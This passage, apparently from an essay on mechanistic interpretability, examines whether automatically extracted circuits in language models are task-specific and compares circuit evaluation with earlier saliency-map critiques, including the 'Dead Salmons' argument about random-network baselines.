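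| Units | Median share, EAP-IG | Median share, RelP | Specific to the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | Barely |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | Mostly |

The last column summarises the ablation results described earlier. Component circuits seem to be so unspecific mainly because they include MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers make up about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. The circuits for all six tasks in that model shared 17 components, including 14 MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. Removing entire MLP layers harms almost any task, so it is not surprising that these circuits pass a test of necessity.

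Components that belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits were not much more specific. For every task except addition, removing them reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on that task. Removing addition's components cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

Changing the unit to learned features didn't solve the problem. On Gemma-2-2B, circuits of autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent. Some inconsistency is expected at this level, since a neuron that helps recall one fact has no reason to matter for another. Li and Subramani also suggest that circuits may share components because the model reuses them, not because the method is mistaken. Even so, a component circuit that looks much the same for every task has a similar problem to a saliency map that outlines the same edges for every class. It may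 correctly identify which parts matter and still explain little of the behaviour.

### Whether interventions make the difference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem, because methods including saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuits can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Barez and colleagues say that debates over attention weights as explanations echo the earlier ones over saliency maps.

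The usual defence is that circuit researchers can intervene inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly agrees, pointing out that few other sciences have complete access to the system they study and can run any intervention they like. But attribution researchers also intervened, by covering parts of images, retraining classifiers on altered data and deleting words from texts.

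A saliency map doesn't describe the intermediate steps of a model's computation, so researchers could not use it to test a claim about one. Wang and colleagues did make such a claim about a circuit: that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Anyone can test this by changing the output of the S-inhibition heads and checking whether the name movers' attention shifts. This advantage is greatest for circuits that researchers have worked out in detail. It is much smaller for a list of the top 10% of components, which doesn't describe what they do.

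Interventions can also support more than one explanation. If a network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, tests of one pathway may succeed without ruling out another. Swapping values between inputs distinguishes more explanations than ablation does, but two incompatible explanations can still both get perfect scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) in which causal methods of this kind produced explanations even for random networks.

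The charge of repeating old mistakes therefore seems fair to the way researchers have often evaluated features and automatically extracted circuits. High interpretability scores became common evidence for autoencoders during the more than six years between the weight test for saliency maps and the study by Heap and colleagues. The charge is less fair to the detailed circuit studies, whose claims were specific enough for later researchers to find faults in them.

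The compute required is a weak reason for leaving out the comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calculates that 20 randomised versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21. Some kinds of randomisation, such as rotating the activations at one layer, need only one forward pass each.
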